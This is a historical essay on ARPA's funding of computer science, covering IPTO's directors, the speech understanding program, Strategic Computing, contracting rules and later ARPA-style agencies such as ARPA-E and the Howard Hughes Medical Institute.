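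Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, remembered the amendment mostly as extra work. In an interview that Gilliam quotes, he said it produced "considerable paperwork" and that he had to defend his projects on a different basis. Requests to Congress for artificial intelligence funding now emphasized its possible uses instead of its theory. When Arthur Norberg asked whether the projects really supported military roles, Roberts replied, "More than they were before they were restated." He added that they had always been useful to the military.

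Roberts also increased the share of IPTO's budget labeled exploratory development. The Pentagon calls this category 6.2, and it is closer to practical use than basic research, which is 6.1. All of IPTO's research had originally been 6.1, but by the early 1970s more than half of the budget was 6.2, and that category provided most of the growth after 1971. Roberts said he maintained basic research, even expanded it somewhat, and added 6.2 projects because Congress would pay for them. But he also moved projects between the categories to suit Congress, so the labels don't reliably show what researchers were doing.

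Having a military customer was sometimes useful. Roberts found the office's packet radios, which sent data between computers by radio, easier to defend because an Army group wanted them. He had also seen Congress refuse ARPA's proposal for research on digging tunnels through hard rock up to ten times faster, on the grounds that it would benefit highways and other civilian projects more than the military.

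During Roberts's term, the amendment mostly annoyed people. The loss of advance funding did more harm. Congress disliked paying for projects years ahead, and Carnegie had to spend the reserve that had protected its students and new professors.

### The speech program meets its targets

Roberts's speech program was easier to explain to Congress than general research in artificial intelligence. He compared the rate at which computers were improving with the progress of speech research, and decided that five years of work would produce usable methods just as computers became fast enough to run them. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell turned the idea into targets for 1976. A successful system would:

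- understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone
- know 1,000 words, within an artificial grammar and a limited subject
- misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of requests
- respond within a few times the length of the spoken request, on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second

The Speech Understanding Research program cost about $3 million a year. Four systems reached the final tests, and Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared them in a 1977 review.

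| System | Main builder | Subject | Vocabulary | Requests misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie | Finding documents | 1,011 words | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie | Finding documents | 1,011 words | About 10% |
| HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") | BBN | Managing a travel budget | 1,097 words | 56% |
| SDC's system, with help from SRI | SDC | Facts about ships | 1,000 words | 76% |

The tests differed in difficulty. At a typical point in a sentence, Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 possible next words, while SDC's allowed about 105 and BBN's about 196. Harpy therefore had far fewer possible sentences to tell apart.

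Harpy also had an efficient way of searching. Before anyone spoke, it combined all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one network of about 15,000 states, each representing a sound. It divided a recording into short segments, compared each segment with stored examples of sounds, and scored the possible paths through the network. At every step it kept only the best-scoring paths. When the speaker finished, it followed the best path backward to recover the words. This method risked dropping the right sentence early, but following every path would have taken far too long.

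Harpy needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, well within the target. But the target was set for a computer much faster than any Carnegie had. On the university's PDP-10, Harpy took about 80 times as long as the speech, so a three-second question took four minutes. Each speaker also had to record about twenty sentences beforehand and keep to the permitted grammar.

The researchers proposed another five years of work, and ARPA declined. George Heilmeier was by then the agency's director, and Norberg's 1991 interview with Newell covers Heilmeier's attempts to cut artificial intelligence research, particularly on speech. Harpy had met its targets but was too slow for any commander to use. Someone interested mainly in applications could reasonably conclude that the program had achieved little, while a researcher could reply that faster computers would fix that.

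The researchers had the better argument. Roberts had planned the program around faster computers, and later speech recognizers also searched networks of sounds and discarded unlikely paths. ARPA made speech a major goal again in the 1980s, after a gap of several years. The numerical targets gave four groups a common test and still let each choose its own method, so they had not held back the research. But meeting the targets did not protect the researchers when a new director wanted something else.

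### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier became director in 1975 and stayed until 1977. He came from industry, where he had helped develop liquid crystal displays, and he thought ARPA (by then DARPA) had spread itself too widely. Gilliam reports that he mocked it as "NSF West." He expected every proposed project to answer a set of questions that became known as the Heilmeier Catechism. The wording and number vary between versions, but they cover the following:

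- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
- What is new in your approach, and why might it succeed?
- Who would care if it worked, and what difference would it make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, would show success?

IPTO's earlier directors had asked similar questions in conversation, as Roberts did before he stopped funding compilers. Under Heilmeier, office directors and program managers had to answer every question before they could get money. Roland and Shiman, quoted by Gilliam, call the questions reasonable but say Heilmeier reportedly applied them with "draconian enthusiasm."

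The questions about cost and final tests were hardest to answer for open-ended research. DENDRAL's developers at Stanford, for example, had been free to change direction halfway through a year. One program manager told the National Research Council that there was "tremendous pressure" in the 1970s to produce work that looked close to an application. Newell remembered Heilmeier saying that the agency had spent $35 million getting the field started and that it was now "time to deliver."

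Heilmeier also interfered with the way IPTO chose its leaders. Licklider, who had returned to run the office in 1974, found it much changed and left the next year. Earlier directors had largely picked their own successors, but according to Telepolis, Heilmeier chose Colonel David Russell because he expected to be able to work with him. Russell had already worked in the office, and Roberts valued him as a manager but said he had no particular background in computing. The appointment probably mattered more than Heilmeier's questions, because researchers could no longer assume that the head of the office would understand their work well enough to defend it.

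People sometimes blame Heilmeier for cuts that began before he arrived. His successor, Robert Fossum, told Congress in 1981 that DARPA's funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. Consumer prices rose by nearly half in those six years, so a flat budget would have lost about a third of its buying power. Fossum's figures cover the whole agency. The Defense Department's support for mathematics and computer science reached a twenty-year low in 1975, Heilmeier's first year.

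Important research continued under him. Robert Kahn, who had worked on the ARPANET at BBN and joined the agency in 1972, kept developing packet radio and, with Vinton Cerf, TCP/IP. These projects had plausible military uses and a manager who could explain those uses. Artificial intelligence researchers, who had promised more and had less to show, had a harder time under the new regime.

### Kahn brings back basic research

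Kahn agreed to become IPTO's director in 1979 on the condition that DARPA spend more on basic computing research. Fossum accepted, and by 1982 the office's budget had reached $82 million, according to Gilliam.

How complete this recovery was depends on which earlier figure is right. Roberts remembered a budget of about $50 million in 1973. Prices had more than doubled by 1982, so Kahn would have needed nearly $110 million to match it. If the congressional figure of $28 million for 1971 is more accurate, about $67 million would have been enough. The 1982 figure is uncertain too. The National Research Council says DARPA's chip-design program alone received more than $93 million that year, so the two sources must be counting different things.

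Kahn moved applied projects into a separate Engineering Applications Office so that the agency could manage basic research more loosely. He supported university work on chip design with few restrictions and did not require it to have a direct military use. But he could not bring back everything that Licklider's contractors had enjoyed. He told an interviewer that the office had started a program to develop new centers of excellence in computer science, and that DARPA phased it out and funded specific ideas instead. A professor could again get large sums for basic research, but money to build a whole department was harder to get.

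### Strategic Computing

Kahn tried to satisfy both researchers and the military with his largest program, the Strategic Computing Initiative. He thought computers needed to become about a thousand times faster before they could run serious artificial intelligence applications, and he wanted to pursue better chips, new software and parallel computers. DARPA presented the initiative to Congress in 1983 as a $600 million program, and Japan's large "Fifth Generation" computer project made the expense easier to justify.

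The program included three demonstrations:

- **The Autonomous Land Vehicle** would find its way across difficult ground using cameras and other sensors.
- **The Pilot's Associate** would help a fighter pilot and respond to spoken commands.
- **Battle Management** would use expert systems to advise naval commanders.

Nearly half of the money went directly to companies, and the plan scheduled technical breakthroughs. IPTO had funded companies before, but its university researchers had rarely had to deliver parts for a military system by a set date.

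The land vehicle project went badly. Its main contractor, Martin Marietta, asked DARPA for precise intermediate goals, then found ways to meet them with as little new technology as possible. Many of the university researchers cared more about interesting methods of computer vision than about making the vehicle work, and their programs often failed when engineers installed them. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase. Carnegie, which had researchers who could also build a working vehicle, continued the research.

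The Pilot's Associate had a willing customer in the Air Force, but its manager thought the demand for an early prototype had forced his team to use less advanced technology than it could have developed. Kahn had seen the same problem. Telepolis quotes him as saying that planners had to consider what they could get "now, versus what might show up in the future."

Some artificial intelligence researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction," and others objected to research that might lead to autonomous weapons. The deadlines probably damaged unfinished research on the Pilot's Associate. The vehicle is a more mixed case, because having to drive outdoors exposed weaknesses that laboratory work had hidden. The program also brought more money for parallel computers, including several projects begun under the chip-design program.

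### The Competition in Contracting Act

In 1984 Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act, which pushed federal agencies to let suppliers compete for contracts. Under a related requirement, agencies had to publish a notice of any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days before starting negotiations. Many researchers who had once agreed on a project with a program manager by telephone now had to submit competing bids.

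The delay was irritating, but the restrictions on conversation affected the research more. Research groups were now competitors, so the law limited what a program manager could discuss with them while he planned a project. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research for the land vehicle, could gather researchers to help write a plan but could not discuss who would do which part. He had to require them by contract to share information and hope that people he had never worked with would cooperate.

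Managers disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Losleben, who ran the chip-design program, said he had twice his old budget but was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program." Ohlander's budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, and he thought the money created more opportunities than the rules took away. His main complaint was that he needed more staff. Gilliam estimates that awards that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months.

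DARPA partly remedied the problem when Stephen Squires, one of its managers, began publishing announcements that described a broad subject and invited ideas, instead of listing detailed requirements. Researchers whom no manager had thought to call could also learn from them that money was available. The method developed into the Broad Agency Announcement, which DARPA still uses.

### The merger of 1986

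Kahn left in 1985. His successor was Saul Amarel, an artificial intelligence researcher who had set up the computer science program at Rutgers University. Amarel thought IPTO and the Engineering Applications Office were competing for resources unnecessarily (*Oral history interview with Saul Amarel*, 1989), and in 1986 DARPA combined them into the Information Science and Technology Office.

The National Research Council sees this as an administrative correction, since it reversed Kahn's earlier division. Telepolis describes it as the end of a special relationship between government and computer scientists, and says that some of IPTO's functions went to other DARPA offices. Newell also thought something had been lost. He said that IPTO's directors had been "guys like us" and that he did not think DARPA's later managers had much of that character.

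The early directors had unusual standing among researchers, as Newell said, but the merger did not cause the loss of that standing. Russell's appointment had already broken with the custom of choosing such directors, while Kahn and Amarel were respected researchers. Most of the changes that university groups noticed had also happened before the office's name disappeared.

### University money in the early 2000s

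The argument returned under Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. In 2005 DARPA told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its total spending on computer science had risen from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount going to universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 percent of the total to 21 percent.

Researchers complained of frequent reviews that could end a project, and of secrecy rules that made it hard to publish or to employ foreign students. DARPA attributed part of the fall in funding to more classified work and to programs moving from university research to development by companies. Tether argued that computer scientists could also get money from projects shared with other disciplines, which the computer science figures might not include.

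Tether often required a written promise from one of the armed services to continue funding a project if it met its goals. This was stricter than Kahn's approach, under which DARPA had built the land vehicle although the Army showed little interest in it. Ambitious work was still possible under Tether. Geoffrey Ling's program on artificial arms controlled through the nervous system began during his tenure and made major advances. But wounded soldiers needed such arms, and few computer science projects had such a clear use. A fall of more than 40 percent in university funding hurt computer science departments, even if some of the money reappeared under other headings.

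### Was the accountability worth it?

Taxpayers had good reasons to want more control. The ILLIAC IV had run far over its budget, and Carnegie had started building a computer without telling ARPA. Researchers outside IPTO's circle had little chance to compete for its money. Mansfield's principle was also reasonable, since Congress could support general science openly through civilian agencies instead of letting the Pentagon do it under a military label.

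The National Research Council adds that some change was natural. By the 1970s nobody had to prove that computing was a serious field. Ten years of research had produced ideas worth trying on a large scale, so Heilmeier was entitled to ask which of them worked.

Two chip programs offer a rough comparison of loose and strict control. DARPA's chip-design program let researchers publish freely and accepted indirect military benefits. It helped produce workstations and processors that companies soon sold. The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which began in 1980, required direct military relevance and restricted publication. It spent more than $900 million in ten years, but few of its chips reached military equipment. The Pentagon's program also depended on a slow purchasing system that research could not fix, so the rules were not the only difference.

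Rewriting a proposal in military terms took researchers time but often left the research unchanged. Heilmeier's questions could even improve a project when the person reading the answers understood the subject. The serious damage came from cuts in long-term support and from deadlines that forced teams to use whatever technology was ready. The contracting law wasted time, which researchers could tolerate, but it also did serious damage by keeping program managers from working out projects with the people who would carry them out.

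## How much of computer science was due to ARPA?

Computer science would almost certainly have developed without ARPA. IPTO probably brought some parts of it forward by several years, especially artificial intelligence and computer networks, and gave those subjects a larger place in the field. People who praise the office often fail to distinguish three claims: that without it the field would not have existed, that it would have developed later, and that its content would have been different. The evidence contradicts the first and gives some support to the other two.

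### The strong claim and the people who make it

Lawrence Roberts, by then a former head of the office, claimed in a 1974 discussion quoted by Telepolis that the country "never would have grown in the computer field the way it did" without ARPA. In DARPA's *50 Years of Bridging the Gap*, Van Atta calls modern computing, including the personal computer and the internet, the agency's most notable technical achievement and traces it to Licklider's vision.

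Allen Newell told Norberg that the ARPA community "defines computer science." But when Norberg proposed to write that the office had changed the face of the field, Newell replied, "That's the mythology." He agreed that the claim had good grounds, but objected that people had made a simple story out of a complicated history.

Norberg planned to describe computing in 1960 and in 1990, then identify which differences had come from work ARPA supported. In 1960, for example, there was hardly any time-sharing or computer graphics. This method can show what ARPA paid for but not what would have happened without it, because much else changed in those thirty years, including the price of computers. The method also favors ARPA because it emphasizes new technologies, which ARPA specialized in starting. Newell observed that computer science has few great laws comparable to those of physics, so its historians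 tend to list new technologies, which are easy to count.

In his published summary, Norberg gave IPTO more credit in some fields than in others. He wrote that its researchers had joined the development of time-sharing and sped it up, but that artificial intelligence "virtually owes its progress" to the office. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) is more cautious about federal funding as a whole. It concludes that this funding "did not single-handedly drive" the computing industry and that its benefits are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to measure.

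Selection bias makes the strong claim look better supported than it is. Historians of the office have relied heavily on interviews, mostly with people it funded or employed. For example, at least ten of the fifteen people interviewed in a Charles Babbage Institute collection on computing at Stanford had worked for ARPA or on research it funded. They could explain what a contract had allowed them to do, but not what the people ARPA turned down might have done with the same money.

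The University of Michigan is an example of how this happens. ARPA ended its computer graphics contract there. Norberg recalled that either Roberts or Robert Taylor told him why. Michigan had trouble getting time-sharing to work on its new IBM computer, and the official did not want to pay for what he saw as a contribution to IBM. Norberg also wanted to hear the professors' side, but they were away when he visited on a holiday weekend.

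People also credit ARPA with work its researchers did before ARPA funded them. Newell called ALGOL, an influential programming language, "very strongly ARPA-influenced," because Alan Perlis and John McCarthy had helped design it. But the international committee that designed ALGOL published its best-known version in 1960, two years before IPTO opened.

### Departments and money outside ARPA

Several universities made computing an academic subject independently of ARPA. Cambridge began a one-year postgraduate diploma in 1953. Purdue founded a computer science department in 1962, the year Licklider arrived in Washington. The University of Toronto, which had run a computing center since 1948, and the University of Manchester started departments in 1964. Cornell followed in 1965 with money from the Sloan Foundation. The consultant Louis Fein, one of the few people in the Stanford interviews with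 no obvious connection to ARPA, had argued in 1959 that American universities should treat computing as a subject of its own.

Computers were also spreading across American campuses. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 universities and found that every research-intensive university had a computer by 1969. Universities acquired them through gifts from manufacturers, NSF grants and their own fundraising. Demand came from many sciences. A field's reliance on hand or mechanical calculation before 1945 accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in computer adoption between fields.

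Someone had to run each campus computer and teach people to program it, and at Carnegie the future computer science department had gathered at the computation center. Many universities would have had the beginnings of such a group whatever ARPA did. But a computer on campus did not guarantee a department, and the study is about how other sciences used the machines.

Newell and Herbert Simon also did pioneering work in artificial intelligence before IPTO existed. Carnegie's business school had a $6 million endowment and money from the Ford Foundation, and IBM was giving computers to universities. In the late 1950s the RAND Corporation paid $800 a month to connect a teletype in Newell's Pittsburgh apartment to its offices in California, so that he and Cliff Shaw could test programs together.

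The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was also willing to make large, trusting awards. Newell recalled serving on an NIH committee that gave $30 million in the early or mid-1960s to a new organization for computing in the life sciences. Wesley Clark was one of the organization's leaders. According to Newell, the leaders could not get along, and the organization collapsed within two or three years.

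Norberg thought this undermined the usual story about ARPA, since IPTO's whole budget in 1965 was at most $18 million. Newell disagreed, saying that the same people had worked with ARPA and had carried its style to another agency. But he also traced them to Lincoln Laboratory, so the style may not have begun at ARPA. Comparing the budgets is also unreliable, because Newell did not say how many years the $30 million covered. Even so, the award suggests that computer researchers could have found another rich patron.

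Newell believed the country would still find money for computing if ARPA disappeared. But he was speaking in 1991, when the importance of computers was obvious. In 1962, a researcher would have had more trouble persuading other agencies to spend as much.

### Would it have come later?

ARPA did not invent most of the technologies that people associate with it, and some important ones owed it little.

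| Development | Where it began | ARPA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Several groups, including MIT, before IPTO opened | Paid for larger systems and regular service |
| Packet switching | RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory | Built the ARPANET |
| Relational databases | IBM | Declined to fund Berkeley's Ingres project |
| Simplified (RISC) processors | IBM | Funded university designs that companies adopted |
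| Unix | Bell Laboratories | Had funded Multics, an influence on it; later funded Berkeley's version |
| Theory of computational complexity | General Electric and the University of Toronto, among others | Supported some theorists at Carnegie |
| Personal computers | Mostly industry | Had funded earlier research and many of the Alto's designers |

Databases are the strongest evidence against the idea that the field depended on ARPA's judgment. The National Research Council reports that ARPA and the Office of Naval Research declined to support Michael Stonebraker's Ingres project because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. NSF, the Air Force's research office and a Navy electronics command funded it instead, and relational databases became a large industry.

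Unix is a mixed case. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing it in 1969, after Bell Laboratories withdrew from the ARPA-funded Multics project. They borrowed ideas from Multics but wanted something much simpler. Without ARPA, they might not have had a large time-sharing system to react against.

ARPA probably sped up time-sharing by a few years at most. MIT had already demonstrated a working system, and by 1965 most computer manufacturers were developing their own. IBM and American Airlines had built Sabre, which let agents in many cities make reservations through a central computer. But Sabre's users followed fixed procedures, whereas ARPA's time-sharing systems let people write and run their own programs. Some manufacturers were responding to Project MAC, so their work is not independent evidence of what would have happened without it.

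Without ARPA, computer networks might have taken longer to develop. AT&T did some research on packet switching but took no part in ARPA's network program. Donald Davies's laboratory in Britain built a network on its own site but not the national one he had proposed. Someone would probably have connected distant computers by packet switching eventually, but ARPA was unusual in having both the money and contractors whose computers it could ask to use.

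Artificial intelligence provides the best evidence that some of the work would have come later without ARPA. IBM and AT&T had small research programs in the field in the 1950s, but cut them back or moved them toward practical subjects once it was clear that basic research might produce nothing to sell for more than ten years. The National Research Council found that most of the field's early money came from the federal government, mainly ARPA. Other agencies usually supported artificial intelligence for particular uses. NASA, for instance, helped fund DENDRAL, Stanford's chemistry software.

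The growth of departments did not closely follow ARPA's budget. The agency's spending power was falling in the early 1970s, when many new departments were recruiting professors and students. ARPA may have trained some of those professors, but by then universities had other reasons to open departments, including demand from students and employers.

### A different kind of computer science

The Netherlands, for example, defined the field differently. In *Computing the future?*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled that the people planning the subject there decided to leave out applications. He argued that computers can be used for anything, so a subject that included all their uses would have no coherence. Delaying the creation of separate departments made this decision possible, and Dijkstra still thought it was right.

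Newell thought separating computer science from applications would not work, because almost everything in the field is connected with use. He thought a significant algorithm matters partly because it helps people get something done. He admitted that if ARPA's researchers had refused to do applied work, they would have created "a different computer science." Dijkstra's account suggests that such a field was possible, though it may have depended on borrowing equipment and techniques from places that pursued applications.

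American universities without ARPA contracts had their own reasons to emphasize different work. In 1965 Oregon State University told NSF that its researchers could send large calculations to a computer at UCLA for at most an hour and a half a day. Some professors traveled to Los Angeles to correct their programs. A department that developed under these conditions would probably have concentrated on numerical calculation or theory, because it could hardly experiment with interactive programs.

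ARPA's money also changed which subjects had prestige. Newell noticed that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, the three top-ranked departments, all had strong artificial intelligence groups, while many lower-ranked departments had little in the subject. He thought other computer scientists resented this. He said that McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford was rich while George Forsythe's department was a "pauper's department," although Forsythe was glad to have the laboratory there. ARPA supported other subjects too, but it seems to have made artificial intelligence more central to American computer science than the field's early results alone would have.

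### Did Licklider choose the wrong kind of computer?

The historian Chigusa Kita questions Licklider's reputation as the father of graphical, interactive computing. Military commanders most needed responsive displays, which early time-sharing systems could not provide. Yet when Licklider had to choose between the two, he usually preferred time-sharing. He did so even for Douglas Engelbart's display research, which lost its first year as a result.

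Kita argues that Licklider cared most about his network of "thinking centers," which depended on time-sharing. She traces the idea for the network to the SAGE air defense network. In his 1957 manuscript, Licklider imagined scientists and engineers using a similar network to think.

ARPA could have put more of its early money into machines like Wesley Clark's LINC, a small computer with a display that a scientist could use alone in a laboratory. Clark, who designed it in the early 1960s, had opposed time-sharing at MIT and wanted one person to work directly with the machine. His method of switching the TX-2 between tasks could have supported time-sharing, but he used it to make the computer handle its display and other devices more smoothly.

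Kita's argument is persuasive about Licklider's first two years, but less so about IPTO as a whole. Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, made graphics a priority, although Norberg told Newell that the graphics program was small beside time-sharing, networking and the ILLIAC IV. Small machines also had serious limits in 1962. The LINC had too little memory for the large programs artificial intelligence researchers were writing, and it did not let people share files with colleagues. If ARPA had followed Clark, personal computing might have advanced sooner, but artificial intelligence and the communities that formed around shared computers would probably have suffered somewhat.

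### The neural network dispute

A more serious charge is that ARPA underfunded research on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The dispute attracts attention because neural networks later became the basis of most artificial intelligence. In the 1960s, ARPA's main laboratories preferred symbolic methods, in which programmers represent facts and rules explicitly.

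The best-known early neural network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with Navy support. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after mistakes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind could not do certain tasks.

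A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is on.

- When both inputs are off, the total is zero. The answer should be "no," so the threshold must be zero or higher.
- When one input is on, the answer should be "yes," so each weight must be above the threshold by itself.
- When both are on, the total is the sum of two weights that are each above the threshold. The perceptron therefore answers "yes," which is wrong.

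Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves this problem, but researchers had no widely used method of training such networks until the 1980s.

Critics point out that ARPA dominated funding for artificial intelligence and relied on advice from researchers it already supported. Minsky led one of its main laboratories. Because ARPA chose people through personal contact, without outside reviewers, it could easily have overlooked a rival approach such as neural networks. Minsky did know that approach well, though, since he had written his doctoral thesis on it.

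Neural networks had real technical problems, and the computers of the time were too slow to train large ones. ARPA was also not the only possible source of money, since the Navy supported Rosenblatt. Proving that ARPA caused the neglect of neural networks would require evidence that it rejected promising proposals or discouraged other agencies from funding them. When Newell said that the rest of the field "has to suffer" while artificial intelligence had the resources, he meant other parts of computer science, not neural networks. ARPA's preferences probably made the neglect worse, but they do not explain why the early networks failed.

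### Materials science and Project AGILE

Other ARPA programs help show whether freedom alone produced IPTO's results. In 1960 the agency began giving universities long-term money for materials research, first at Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania. It eventually supported laboratories at twelve universities, where physicists, chemists and metallurgists shared expensive equipment. NSF took over the laboratories in 1972.

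Defense Media Network's *DARPA* claims that the agency arguably "invented" materials science, information technology and behavioral science as areas of technological pursuit. The claim is most plausible for materials science, because ARPA's laboratories brought together people who had worked in separate departments. But Northwestern already had a materials science department when ARPA's program began. Similarly, Purdue founded its computer science department without needing IPTO. The claim is weak for behavioral science. A research center for the subject was operating at Stanford in 1955, three years before ARPA existed. ARPA's behavioral science program, which Licklider ran alongside IPTO, did not create a comparable new discipline.

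Project AGILE, which supported the war in Vietnam, also had a great deal of freedom. William Godel, ARPA's deputy director, proposed it, and it lasted about ten years. Defense Media Network calls much of it naive, poorly managed and hardly scientific, with little oversight. Some of its work was useful, including early research on night vision and tests that led to the M16 rifle. Around the early 1970s, ARPA's director Steven Lukasik closed most of the project and moved the parts worth keeping into a new office.

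AGILE had as much freedom as the university programs, so freedom alone cannot explain why the university programs did better. AGILE looked for quick solutions to problems in a war that its managers poorly understood, and its secrecy kept most outside researchers from criticizing the work. IPTO and the materials laboratories could give people years to learn a subject and train students. Their researchers usually published their results, so scientists who did not depend on ARPA could find mistakes.

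## Has this way of funding worked elsewhere?

Parts of it have worked elsewhere. The evidence is strongest for giving excellent scientists several years of freedom, and weaker for letting a well-informed official choose projects. But most of the agencies that copied ARPA adopted its later habits of short projects and technical targets, so their record offers little evidence about IPTO's long support for whole university groups.

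### Which ARPA did they copy?

The United States set up ARPA-style agencies for homeland security in 2002, for intelligence a few years later, and for energy in 2009. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, mention a Japanese program, ImPACT, also modeled on DARPA.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify four features of the "ARPA model":

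- The agency is independent, has few layers of management, and can hire and sign contracts quickly.
- Program managers design their own programs after talking to researchers.
- The managers choose which projects to fund.
- They then manage those projects closely, using technical milestones.

Licklider would have recognized the first three. The fourth became prominent later, under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s. ARPA-E, the energy agency, has all four. Its program directors serve for about three years and may spend half that time designing one program. A typical program might divide $30 million among ten teams over three years.

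The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that supports biomedical scientists, gives researchers freedom closer to what Carnegie and Utah had, although it is not one of the agencies modeled on ARPA.

| | Early IPTO centers | ARPA-E | Howard Hughes Medical Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A group and its leader | A project with technical targets | A scientist and his or her laboratory |
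| Usual length | Several years, often renewed | About three years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| Who chooses | The office's director | A program director, who also reads outside reviews | A panel of senior scientists |
| Freedom to change subject | Wide, within a broad purpose | Limited by agreed milestones | Wide |
| If the work disappoints | Support usually faded out | The agency may cancel the project | Two more years of support while the scientist finds other money |

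The stricter version of ARPA had successes too. Cheney and Van Atta describe how, in the mid-1970s, DARPA developed the first stealth aircraft, which enemy radar could hardly detect. Heilmeier refused to build a prototype until the Air Force agreed to support it. The prototype flew in 1977, and the Air Force received its first stealth fighter in 1981. Insisting on a military customer worked better for an aircraft with a definite purpose than for research on artificial intelligence.

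The same program shows that well-connected managers can overlook a capable contractor. DARPA did not at first invite Lockheed because it did not consider the company active in that kind of aircraft. Lockheed asked to join without pay and won the contract. Cheney and Van Atta warn that they did not choose their nine cases at random and that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases.

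Writers also disagree about which subjects suit the model. Azoulay and colleagues think it needs a practical mission with measurable goals, and they doubt it would suit an aim such as understanding the human brain. Early IPTO would have had trouble meeting this standard, since nobody had a measure of progress toward interactive computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Does NIH Need a DARPA?* argues instead that DARPA's methods suit science as well as engineering, citing time-sharing and packet switching. Those examples do not settle the matter, because both projects built systems that either worked or did not.

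### ARPA-E and the newer agencies

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who helped write *Funding Breakthrough Research*, had access to ARPA-E's internal records. The agency asks outside experts to score proposals, but its program directors can ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney found that if the agency had funded only the proposals with the highest average scores, about half of the projects it chose between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected. The directors' choices also included more proposals on which the reviewers disagreed.

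These findings show that the directors used their freedom, but not that they used it well. For evidence on results, Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison of ARPA-E's awards with similar awards from other parts of the Department of Energy. ARPA-E's awards were more likely to lead to patents, at least as likely to lead to publications, and more likely to lead to both.

This result is encouraging but hard to attribute to the directors' judgment. The department's other offices mostly fund either basic or applied research, while ARPA-E looks for new inventions, so we would expect it to produce more patents. A better test would compare the projects that directors funded despite low scores with the highly rated projects in the same programs. All four authors had also taken part in a National Academies review of ARPA-E, so they knew the agency unusually well but were also somewhat close to it.

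ARPA-E's directors applied milestones flexibly. They increased budgets and extended projects more often than they cut them, although projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Some targets also influenced people outside the program. In 2010 the agency required applicants to its electricity storage program to aim for a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry adopted that figure as a benchmark.

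Two newer agencies are harder to judge. The United States created ARPA-H for health research in 2022, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023. In 2018, nine years after ARPA-E received its first money, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that it did not yet have a success comparable to the internet or GPS. They added that one great success can justify many failures, but may come too late to help politicians decide whether to keep an agency. ARPA-H and ARIA are younger than ARPA-E was then, so it would be unfair to call either a failure for lacking a famous invention.

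### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known test of long-term funding that tolerates failure comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health.

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammals' cells. NIH gave him the grant, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. The method worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi believed he would have lost his funding if good results had not come in time. Most scientists in his position would probably have taken the advice.

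The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists rather than projects and lets those scientists change direction. When an appointment comes up for renewal, the scientist submits only five papers from the past five years. The first review is lenient. About 15 percent of the scientists lost their appointments at that stage, and their recent publications made no clear difference to the decision. At the second review, about 28 percent of those who remained lost their appointments, and publications mattered much more.

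The study compared 73 scientists who received Hughes appointments between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists. The prizes were too small to run a laboratory on, so the winners still needed NIH money. Because the Hughes scientists already had better records, the study gave more weight to prize winners who had looked like plausible Hughes candidates, and left out 49 people who had no good match. It then measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

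| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences | 55% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | About twice as many |
| Papers cited less than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The last row is important because we would normally expect better scientists to have fewer failures. The Hughes scientists had more successes and more failures, which suggests that they were taking greater risks. They also changed research topics more than the prize winners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. When they applied to NIH for extra money, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners.

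The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged them at three years, the usual length of an ARPA-E project, would have concluded that the extra freedom had achieved nothing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The study's margin of error for the most-cited 1 percent of papers ranges from about 23 percent more such papers to more than three times as many. A writer on the blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true."

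Hughes did not award its appointments at random. Its panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something bold, and who might have done so with NIH money too. The appointments also came with large research budgets, and the Hughes scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants, so part of the benefit may have come from having more money. Detailed advice from eminent reviewers may also have helped the Hughes investigators, and IPTO's contractors did not regularly receive such advice.

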